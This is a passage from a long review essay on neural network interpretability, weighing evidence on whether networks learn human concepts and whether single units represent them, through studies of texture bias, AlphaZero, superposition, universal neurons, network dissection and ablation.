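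The smoothing removed only about half of the fine detail by the researchers' own measures, so the figure of 80% may understate how much networks need texture. But a network that relied mainly on texture should have done much better on the shuffled pictures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the two tests measure different things. Mixed pictures show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but the two seldom conflict in ordinary pictures.

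The reliance on texture also depends on training. Geirhos and Michaelis made the same type of network rely on shape by training it on pictures with altered textures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar change from training modelled on how human vision develops. Like the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained, these networks needed special training to become more humanlike.

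### Chess concepts, old and new

Image networks learn from photographs that people took and labelled, so it is hard to tell whether they rediscovered human concepts or copied them. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned by playing against itself, without human supervision.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for many human chess concepts in the program's network. They used probing, in which a simple model predicts from the network's activations whether a concept applies, such as whether a king is in danger. This resembles the first step of Kim and colleagues' method. Probing different layers at different stages of training showed where and when human concepts appeared. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also assessed how the program's opening play developed.

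This is better evidence for rediscovery than anything from image classifiers, though a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Chess is also an unusually favourable case because AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal.

Even so, AlphaZero's concepts don't seem to be limited to human ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting concepts from the network that go beyond existing chess knowledge, along with positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied such positions, and all of them got better at solving them.

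Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players might also have learned which moves tend to work in such positions without understanding the concept behind them. But the study suggests that a network can learn useful concepts that the best human players lack, and that people can at least partly learn these concepts.

### Artefacts and proxies

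We may learn little about a thing from a feature that predicts it well. Buckner compares such features to artefacts, meaning patterns that come from the way we process a signal. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was, but the flare came from the camera. Buckner used to get a visual migraine on one forest cycle route, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but they were not a property of the forest.

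We can't dismiss a feature as an artefact just because people don't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. Someone who ignored these contrasts would struggle to understand the birds' mating displays. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on our purposes. Lens flares usually spoil a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* films.

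Buckner suggests tracing how each kind of feature arises and checking whether very different methods also find it. The evidence on the second point is mixed for non-robust features. Networks with different designs appear to share these features, which suggests that they are real patterns in the data, but Li and colleagues found them of little use to methods that learn without labels.

He also suggests testing whether we can use a feature to control what it predicts. If a network found a pattern in proteins that let biologists make a protein fold in a chosen way, this would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. The test works less well for photographs, since altering a pattern in a picture of a dog has no effect on the dog.

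The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that networks learn concepts. According to Freiesleben's summary of Boge's 2023 paper, networks develop "functional concept proxies", which support the same inferences as a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. For example, a network might have a proxy for "shoe" that reliably leads to the right label but has no connection to feet, walking or shops. Boge also thinks that networks can develop proxies for scientific concepts that people don't have and may never have.

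A proxy could pass both of Freiesleben's tests of representation (coactivation and functional role). To tell the proxy from the concept, we would need to test the network in situations where the missing connections matter, but a network that only labels pictures may never encounter such situations.

Freiesleben suspects that useful concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do. This is plausible but not very informative by itself, because under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, any weighted average of two useful features is also useful. There are infinitely many such averages, and hardly any have names. How much of a network's accuracy depends on features people don't use matters more for interpretability. The mislabelling experiment suggests that such features can support a good deal of the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

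Freiesleben adds that networks often give features the wrong importance. A panda's fur might have a texture typical of gibbons, but its shape should still identify it as a panda. A network could therefore have only human concepts and still weigh them in a way that no person would.

### Concepts that people could learn

Interpretability might not require networks to rediscover human concepts if people can learn the concepts that networks use. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a weaker premise of this kind, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn if those algorithms generalise to new cases. They accept that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network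 through the causal steps inside it, can't succeed unless the principle is true.

One reason for optimism is that a network can generalise only if it has learned regularities, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with this kind of compression, but they note that zipping a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. A network's algorithm might have a short description that no person could follow. They call the principle a conjecture, and interpretability's need for it is not evidence that it is true.

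The grandmasters are an encouraging example, but non-robust image features are a harder case because people may never learn to see them. We might still be able to describe these features precisely and predict what happens when they change. Buckner notes that an explanation can be accurate and fit well with other theories even if it never gives us an intuitive sense of understanding. Whether such an explanation would satisfy the principle depends on what we count as understanding.

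The weaker premise loses much of the original argument's appeal. If networks rediscover human concepts, a researcher can look at what activates a unit and name it with a word she already has. That name may well be wrong if the concepts are merely ones people could learn, and people readily see familiar things in pictures of what a unit responds to. Someone has to work out what the concept is and then teach it to others. Schut and colleagues needed a new method and some of the world's best players to do this even in a domain as limited as chess.

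The weaker premise is also very hard to refute, because researchers who fail to understand a network after ten years might still succeed in the eleventh. To test the premise, we would have to specify how much time and help people can have. Even if researchers understood the network within those limits, that would not be evidence that human concepts are close to optimal, since people might have had to learn most of the concepts from the network.

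Explanatory optimism doesn't give us a reason to look for concepts in single units either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the features that matter in a network's computation generally aren't neurons or parameters. They compare these features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover.

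## Why a shared concept need not sit in a single unit

Even if a network has learned exactly the concepts people use, a researcher still has to find where it keeps them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction from the philosophy of representation between content and vehicle. The content is what a representation stands for, such as wheels. The vehicle is whatever carries that content, which could be one unit's activation or a pattern across a thousand units. The premise that networks rediscover human concepts is only about content, and the premise that each concept sits in a single unit adds a claim about vehicles.

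### Two concepts mixed across two units

Suppose again that *a* and *b* record how strongly wheels and windows are present in a picture. One network stores *a* in its first unit and *b* in its second. Another network stores these two numbers instead:

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A picture with only wheels (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) gives *u* = 0.71 and *v* = 0.71. A picture with only windows gives *u* = 0.71 and *v* = −0.71. Someone who watches *u* alone can't tell these pictures apart, because *u* responds equally to wheels and windows.

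The next layer can still undo the mixing, because any weighted sum of *a* and *b* is also a weighted sum of *u* and *v*:

$$pa + qb = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2}}\,u + \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{2}}\,v$$

If the first network's next layer uses the weights 3 and 1, the second network can use 2.83 and 1.41 to produce the same output, and therefore the same loss. Engineers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, but it doesn't favour either network here because both pairs of squares add up to 10.

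On a graph of *a* against *b*, changing from one network to the other rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Rotations and flips preserve the distances between pictures, so similarity measures based on those distances can't distinguish the two networks.

### What the identifiability theorems guarantee

Identifiability theory is the study of when a learner must recover the factors that produced its data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. The theorem assumes that an unknown process turns hidden factors, such as the objects in a scene and their colours, into pictures. A network learns to label the pictures, and its final layer takes weighted sums of the activations it receives. Under the theorem's assumptions, if the network reaches the lowest possible loss, each of those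 activations is a weighted sum of the factors.

This is surprising because both the process that makes the pictures and the network that processes them can be highly nonlinear. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. It holds whether the network stores *a* and *b* or *u* and *v*.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which may not happen in practice, and that the network has as many activations as factors. Klindt and colleagues think that real networks usually represent many more factors than they have activations.

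They also tested whether a real vision network adds concepts together in this way. If it does, its activations for an elephant plus its activations for a pink ball should be close to its activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sums of activations matched significantly better than a baseline, while sums of the pictures' pixels did not. This supports the idea that activations are weighted sums of factors, but it can't show which axes the network uses, because *u* and *v* add up just as well as *a* and *b*.

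Even less is certain when a learner has no labels. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many ways to mix two or more independent factors into new ones, each depending on every old factor, without changing the data. The learner therefore can't tell which set of factors produced the data unless it makes further assumptions.

In the two-unit example, suppose *a* and *b* are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Their graph is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so *u* and *v* are also independent and follow that bell curve. If wheels and windows are instead both rare, most pictures have neither and very few have both. Nearly all the pictures with at least one then lie along two lines, which reveal the original axes. A researcher could use these lines to recover the concepts from the activations, but doing so wouldn't put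 the concepts in separate units.

These results also depend on the assumption that there is a correct list of factors. If *a* is an object's width and *b* its height, then *u* measures its size and *v* measures how much wider it is than tall. All four are human concepts, so whether *u* counts as a mixture or as a unit for a single concept depends on which of them are on the list. Williams and colleagues argue that networks may have no single true decomposition, much as biologists can study an animal's organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. This is another reason to choose the list of concepts before examining a network.

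### How ReLU can favour the units' own axes

The second network can undo its mixing only if the activations reach the next layer intact, and ReLU can prevent this. A picture with only windows gives *u* = 0.71 and *v* = −0.71, which ReLU turns into 0.71 and 0. A picture with wheels and windows both half present (*a* = *b* = 0.5) also gives 0.71 and 0, so the next layer receives the same values for both pictures. If the network had stored *a* and *b* separately, ReLU would not have changed them, since neither is ever negative.

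Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the computation treats the units' axes differently from other directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says this is why a single neuron in such a layer can meaningfully represent a concept. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, which matches networks down to individual units, relies on the same property.

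However, ReLU rules out only some mixtures. If two units compute *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, for example, ReLU leaves both unchanged because neither sum is ever negative. A network could also add a bias of 1 to *v*, which keeps it from going negative as long as *a* and *b* stay between 0 and 1, and subtract the 1 in the next layer. A privileged basis therefore makes the units' axes matter but doesn't ensure that each unit represents a single human concept.

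Some parts of a network don't apply a function like ReLU. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write that no operation singles out the axes of this list, so a concept could lie in any direction.

### Neurons that recur across language models

If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separately trained networks to share them. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they searched four other models for the neurons whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

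Some neurons will match by luck because there are so many to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the resulting correlations from the original ones. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

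Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle dictates the threshold, and more neurons would have passed a lower one. But they had also chosen the conditions most likely to produce matches, and they took the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong thing to study for most of a network's behaviour.

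The neurons that did recur were often easy to interpret. The most common type responded to one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded most to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to medical text or to places in Canada. The location premise therefore seems roughly true of some concepts, though many of these neurons respond more to the form of a text than to anything it describes.

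The recurring neurons were also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect if each responded to one rare thing. The inputs to the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, which tends to result from adding many unrelated influences. This fits the idea that most neurons mix many concepts.

### Privileged axes in brains and language models

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about single cells. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one particular person across several formats, while many in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tuning of individual neurons matters, or only how the whole population arranges its representations.

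According to *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the same tunings recur from person to person in the brain's high-level perceptual areas, even though other tunings could carry the same information with the same geometry. The recurring tunings include selective responses to faces, places and food.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, report that Khosla and colleagues found privileged axes in vision and hearing networks as well. They extended the test to the residual streams of 12 language models. They gave the models 627 sentences, matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, and measured the correlation between the matched units on sentences they hadn't used for the matching. Then they rotated one model's activations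 at random and repeated the procedure.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs of models. De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the sentences. Rotation lowered that correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It also slightly weakened the match between the models' axes and linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

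In every comparison, however, the best rotation the researchers found did better than the models' own axes. For the linguistic features, one rotation served all the features about as well as a separate rotation for each. This may have been easy to achieve, since there were only 23 labels and ratings to match and each model has hundreds of axes. But it shows that the features could have matched units much more closely than they did after training. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", and report that the axes of vision networks and sensory cortices come much closer to the best rotation.

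Barez and colleagues' account of the residual stream doesn't predict even this small preference. Training may explain it. Adam, a common training method, scales the update of each weight separately, so it treats the axes differently even where the network's design doesn't. In a separate comparison of models during training, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 at the start, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

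De Varda and colleagues point out that a privileged axis can still respond to several things. To pass their test, a unit has to carry more information about its target than a random direction does, which is a much weaker requirement than representing a single concept.

### Why training can spread a concept over many units

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed distributed representation in 1986, long before today's networks. One argument for it is that similar things can share units. If "robin" and "sparrow" have most of their units in common, a network that learns that robins lay eggs will also tend to predict that sparrows do. If each bird had only its own unit, the network would have to learn the fact twice.

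Dropout also encourages a network to spread a concept across units. Suppose it switches off each unit half the time during training and doubles the activations of the rest to keep the average the same. If one unit carries the concept "wheel" at a strength of 1, the next layer receives either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If four units each carry a quarter of the signal, the standard deviation falls to 0.5.

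Dropout only partly supports the objection that Freiesleben and colleagues base on it, because it mainly discourages a network from giving a concept only one unit. The four units could still each respond only to wheels, and a researcher could interpret any of them correctly. She would be misled only if she removed one, saw little change and concluded that the network didn't use the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, although the dropout in their models didn't apply to the neurons directly. One possible explanation is that several neurons with independent errors detect a feature more reliably together. Another is that the neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. In that case, a neuron that appears to stand for one word would also respond to rare features that a researcher could easily miss.

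### Storing more concepts than units

If each concept needs four duplicate units of its own, a layer of 1,000 units can hold only 250 concepts. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022, is that networks exceed such limits by letting concepts overlap.

Two concepts can share a unit with little interference if they are sparse, meaning usually absent. Suppose a network has only one unit, which can be positive or negative, for the concepts "wheel" and "window". Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the two concepts in a picture, each positive if the concept is present and zero if it is absent. The unit stores *a* − *b*. The next layer can recover *a* by applying ReLU to this value, and *b* by applying ReLU to its negative, unless both concepts are present. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, this method fails in only one picture in 10,000, whereas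 a unit used for wheels alone would miss the windows in one picture in 100. But if each concept appeared independently in half of all pictures, they would interfere in a quarter of them.

With more units, a network can use directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two concepts have directions that overlap by 0.1. When one concept is present at a strength of 1, the other appears to be present at 0.1, and the next layer can use a bias to ignore such a weak signal. But if 30 unrelated concepts are present at once, their errors can add up to as much as 3, which could hide a real signal.

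Klindt and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements, to describe the limit. If there are *N* possible concepts and at most *K* are present at once, the number of units *M* has to satisfy this condition for some constant *C*:

$$M > C\,K\log\frac{N}{K}$$

Leaving out the constant, a million concepts would need about 115 units if 10 were present at once, and about 6,900 if 1,000 were. These are limits for a good recovery method. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that a single layer of weighted sums followed by ReLU cannot match the best recovery method, so a network's own next layer may not be able to use that many concepts.

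Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established that superposition occurs in large language models. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts don't prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such units can arise even when there are enough units for every concept. The network that stores *u* and *v* is a simple example, with two units for two concepts.

Mixing can hide concepts that networks share, whatever causes it. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate overlapping concepts, to small artificial models. Agreement between the models typically rose when the researchers compared the separated codes instead of the original neurons. They found similar increases between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains.

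## Tests of whether single units stand for concepts

To test whether a unit stands for wheels, researchers usually start by finding out what activates it. Activation maximisation builds a picture by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation. Attackers make adversarial examples in much the same way, but activation maximisation targets a unit inside the network and can change the picture far more.

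Suppose a unit's activation is the brightness of the left half of a picture minus the brightness of the right half. The procedure will produce a picture that is white on the left and black on the right, and the researcher can conclude that the unit detects a vertical edge. Pictures for units in later layers may contain things like eyes and fur, and someone has to judge what they show.

This is partial evidence of coactivation. Olah and colleagues point out that everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the unit's activation. But the picture doesn't show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs or whether the network's answers depend on the unit.

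### Curve detectors and a unit with several meanings

*Zoom In* bases its claims about features, circuits and universality on more than such pictures. Its best-supported example is a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Photographs that strongly activate one of these units contain curves at the expected angle, and so do the artificial drawings that activate it. If a researcher gradually rotates a photograph, one unit stops responding and the next in the family starts.

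Olah's team also found that the weights leading into a curve detector from simpler detectors are arranged along a curve, and that the later units that use its output detect shapes like circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights of a replacement detector by hand, it behaved much like the original.

Activation maximisation reveals nothing about a unit's functional role, as Freiesleben objects, but the weights give some evidence of it because they show how later units use the curve detectors. They don't show how much the network's final answers depend on those detectors. Curves are also much simpler than most of the concepts people care about, and Olah and colleagues note that many researchers who accept that edge detectors exist doubt that there are units for ears or faces.

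Unit 55 in the same network's mixed4e layer responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Freiesleben and colleagues looked at three pictures generated for this unit and listed cat heads, car bodies and bees. Both lists may be accurate, but each omits something on the other. Such polysemantic units also make the weights hard to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relations.

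The result of activation maximisation can also depend on the starting noise. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two scores, one for cats and one for cars. If the noise looks slightly more like a cat, the procedure will turn it into a cat, and a researcher who runs it only once will not discover that the unit also responds to cars.

A picture of a unit's ideal input can be misleading even when the unit has only one meaning. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, borrow Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random static. The picture for this unit may be a plain grey square, because grey is the most likely value for every pixel, even though real static almost never looks like that.

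Freiesleben also worries that the people who name the pictures expect to find human concepts, and that the pictures are strange enough for them to see what they expect. If the unit also responds to a texture nobody notices, its name won't include the texture.

### Network dissection

A more systematic method is to fix the list of concepts in advance, as Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did. They assembled pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the regions that people had marked for each concept:

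$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

*M* is the region where the unit is most active in a picture, *L* is the region people marked for the concept, and the sums run over the pictures. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, people marked 800 pixels as "wheel", and 300 pixels are in both. The union is then 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.2.

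Bau's team counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, which is a low bar. If the unit's regions and the wheels each cover 1,000 pixels, the unit passes if they share just 77, so more than 90% of its strongest activity can fall outside the wheels.

Network Dissection explains that a threshold other than 0.04 changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, though Freiesleben complains that the threshold comes without an explanation. This justifies using 0.04 to compare networks, but not concluding that a unit with a score of 0.05 represents wheels.

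He also reports that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, and that up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane". These figures apparently come from the paper's charts and sample pictures, since its text doesn't state them. A score of 0.3 is a closer match than it sounds, because two regions of equal size get that score when 46% of each lies within the other. The method also limits the scores. If people marked 5% of all pixels as "sky", a unit whose strongest activity fell entirely within the sky would cover only a tenth of it and score about 0.1.

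He also claims that only a small fraction of ResNet's units match a concept, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures. A quarter of the roughly 1,200 concepts is about 300, and he says that most concepts match many units. The last convolutional layer of this ResNet has 2,048 units, and the method gives each unit only its best label. If more than half of the 300 concepts have at least two units in that layer and the rest have at least one, over a fifth of its units must match a concept.

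### What the labels and the rotation test show

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. They accepted a human-written label for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. For those 194 units, a second group accepted 91% of the human labels, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic ones. Just over half of the layer's units therefore had an automatic label that people found fitting. But the raters saw only the regions where a unit was most active, so they could have accepted a label for a unit that also responds, more weakly, to something else.

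People and the algorithm sometimes gave the same unit different names. For example, people labelled one unit "windows", while the algorithm labelled it as the texture "chequered". Both names fit an office block, so a researcher would need pictures of round windows and chequered tablecloths to choose between them.

The experiment that best supports studying single units used a random rotation to mix all 256 units. A later layer could undo the rotation, so no information was lost, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If every direction were equally easy to interpret, that number should have stayed about the same. The units' own axes therefore matter in this network, much more than de Varda and colleagues later found in the residual streams of language models.

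Training conditions also affected the number of detectors. Networks trained to label scenes had more object detectors than networks trained to label objects. The scene labels did not identify the objects in each scene, so this is some evidence that networks can learn concepts that are not in their labels. Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

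The version of AlexNet without dropout had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, the opposite of what Freiesleben and colleagues would lead us to expect. That version lacked dropout in its later layers, but the researchers counted detectors in an earlier one, so the result is only indirect evidence about how dropout affects the units it switches off.

### Removing units

Network dissection tests only coactivation. To test a unit's functional role, researchers usually ablate it, meaning they set its activation to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. Bolei Zhou and colleagues did this in a 2018 follow-up. According to Freiesleben, removing a unit had little effect on overall accuracy but reduced performance on the most affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

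Freiesleben finds these effects too small for units that supposedly represent concepts. But a network that can't detect a car's wheels may still recognize the car by its windows and headlights, so removing a unit that represents wheels should lower accuracy only by as much as wheels contribute. We could estimate that contribution by covering the wheels in the photographs. If removing the unit lowers accuracy on cars by 8 points, the unit accounts for most of the wheels' contribution if covering them lowers accuracy by 9 points, but very little of it if covering them lowers accuracy by 60.

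He also infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little damage, which doesn't follow from the small effects of removing one. Suppose each unit adds 1 to a total when an airplane is present, and the network answers "airplane" if the total is above 20. The network would still recognise airplanes after losing any 16 of the units, which leaves a total of 21, but not after losing 17.

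A well-known example from text is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict text. Its activation indicated whether a review was favourable. But when Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Other language results give more support to the idea that single units stand for concepts. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Fahim Dalvi and colleagues in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

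### Whether networks need selective units

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network's most class-selective units, those whose responses differ most from one class to another, are also its most important. Networks with more selective units didn't generalise better, and sometimes generalised worse. Removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing units that responded to a confusing mixture of classes. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues found the same when they removed single units, but when they removed many together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.

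Ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because the rest of the network learned its weights while those units were present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the loss that penalised class selectivity during training. Networks with less selectivity performed about as well as ordinary ones, and some performed better. In a follow-up study, the less selective networks were also more robust to naturally degraded images. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, though Freiesleben notes that doing so could make networks more resistant to adversarial attacks.

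This is good evidence that a network can do without units devoted to particular classes, but weaker evidence that it can do without units for concepts. A unit that responded only to wheels would respond to cars, buses and bicycles alike, so it would have low class selectivity even if it detected wheels perfectly. Penalising class selectivity might even encourage such units, because a unit for a concept shared by many classes is less selective for any one of them. And even if networks can work without selective units, an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

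### Redundancy and self-repair

A unit may also matter more than its removal suggests because other parts of the network take over. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed attention heads (components that move information between words) from language models. Later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. This self-repair differs from redundancy, in which units carry the same information all along, because the later components change how they behave.

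Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing gets worse at once, but if they permanently destroy the region, the bird recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the areas that receive signals from the region. Setting a unit to zero may similarly give later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training, so some of the resulting errors may be unrelated to the concept.

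Removing units in combination can help separate these explanations. Mice keep up a pattern of brain activity while they wait to make a planned movement. The pattern quickly recovered when researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, but not before the wait ended when they silenced it in both, so each side could evidently restore the other. The equivalent experiment for the airplane units would be to remove them one at a time, then in growing groups, and compare the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size.

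If the groups turned out to matter, the concept would still have a functional role, but it would no longer sit in a single unit. This might not be a problem for a researcher who can identify all 37 units, but it would be for one who had found three of them and thought she could control how the network recognises airplanes.

### Cases where the units do matter

Some of the best positive evidence comes from networks that generate pictures, because researchers can see what disappears from a picture when they change particular units. In a study of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, David Bau and colleagues identified sets of units that control whether things such as windows and people appear. Leavitt and Morcos praise the study for changing the units rather than only correlating their activity with windows, and Freiesleben calls it a strong step in the right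 direction. In 2020 Bau's team also reported single interpretable units that changed a network's behaviour when manipulated.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learned without category labels. They learned to represent different views of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently. Groups of units nevertheless became selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing different groups caused different, selective deficits in recognition.

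This result nearly meets the stricter version of the functional test, which requires that unrelated abilities remain intact. It also can't be a by-product of category labels, though people still chose what to photograph. But the evidence again concerns groups of units, and a group can function as a concept even if no single unit in it would pass either test.

Showing that a unit affects the output doesn't establish what the unit does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). If removing a unit makes a network worse at recognising office blocks, the unit is causally relevant whether we label it "windows" or "chequered".

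### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether single neurons stand for concepts. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother. Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells of roughly this kind in 1967, and in 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues described macaque neurons that responded best to complex visual stimuli. Such cells seemed to explain how the brain represents objects. Later researchers focused more on what many neurons encode together. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the population after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for that information.

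Hu and colleagues think that research on image networks has repeated this history, from the excitement over selective units to the discovery that a unit's selectivity doesn't always match its importance. They want researchers to treat the choice between neurons, groups and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test, rather than conclude that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) goes further in defending single neurons, arguing that biological constraints can make a neuron's responses fit the brain's algorithm so closely that the responses reveal which algorithm the brain uses.

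Even when brains and networks both have parts that respond most to faces, their selectivity may differ. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Murty (2026) searched 35 trained networks for units that responded more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category. They used pictures that neuroscientists use to find such regions in people. They found such units in trained networks, but no untrained network met the same criterion. They then compared the units' average responses to 515 photographs with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same photographs.

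After correction for noise, the median correlation between the responses of two people's face regions was 0.98. The best network's face units fell short of this human level by 0.32. Some of the brain's regions for other categories generally resembled the human face region more than the networks' face units did. The face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and the body units were unusually sensitive to visible limbs. Testing with a different set of pictures also identified a very different set of units, so whether a unit is labeled a "face unit" may depend as much on the pictures used as on the unit itself.

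Dipani and Murty removed the face-selective units and measured how well the remaining units predicted brain activity. They did not measure how well the network recognised faces. Their results show that the selective units' concept of a face differs from what the human face region responds to, but they don't show that the network makes no use of that concept. Hu and colleagues, who include Murty, nevertheless cite the study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task.

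### Neurons in newer networks

AlexNet, InceptionV1 and the network with the sentiment neuron are now of mainly historical interest, but researchers still look for meaningful neurons in newer networks. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using records from an emergency department. They compared its activations with diagnoses such as heart failure and obesity. The network's inputs already contained some related information, such as an entry covering fluid and electrolyte disorders in general. For each neuron they measured how much its activation revealed about each diagnosis, and defined its selectivity as that diagnosis's share of the total:

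$$\text{selectivity}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j)}{\sum_{c} I(i,c)}$$

*I(i, j)* is the normalised mutual information between neuron *i* and diagnosis *j*. If a neuron scores 0.06 for heart failure and 0.14 for all other diagnoses combined, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3. If the researcher drops some diagnoses so that the others add up to only 0.06, the selectivity rises to 0.5, although the neuron hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues compared the scores with those from shuffled records to see which were higher than expected by chance. Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed for any diagnosis. The researchers used a strict correction for the number of comparisons, so they may have missed weaker associations. They also didn't remove any neurons.

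Evidence from biology is more encouraging. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) examined a network for genomic data and selected 112 of its 352 units for closer study. Units in the first layer matched short DNA patterns that are bound by particular proteins with known roles in the relevant cell types. Biologists had found these patterns independently and nobody had given them to the network, so this is good evidence that a network can rediscover a scientific concept and represent it in a single unit. However, as with edges in photographs, the concepts are simple and the units are next to the input.

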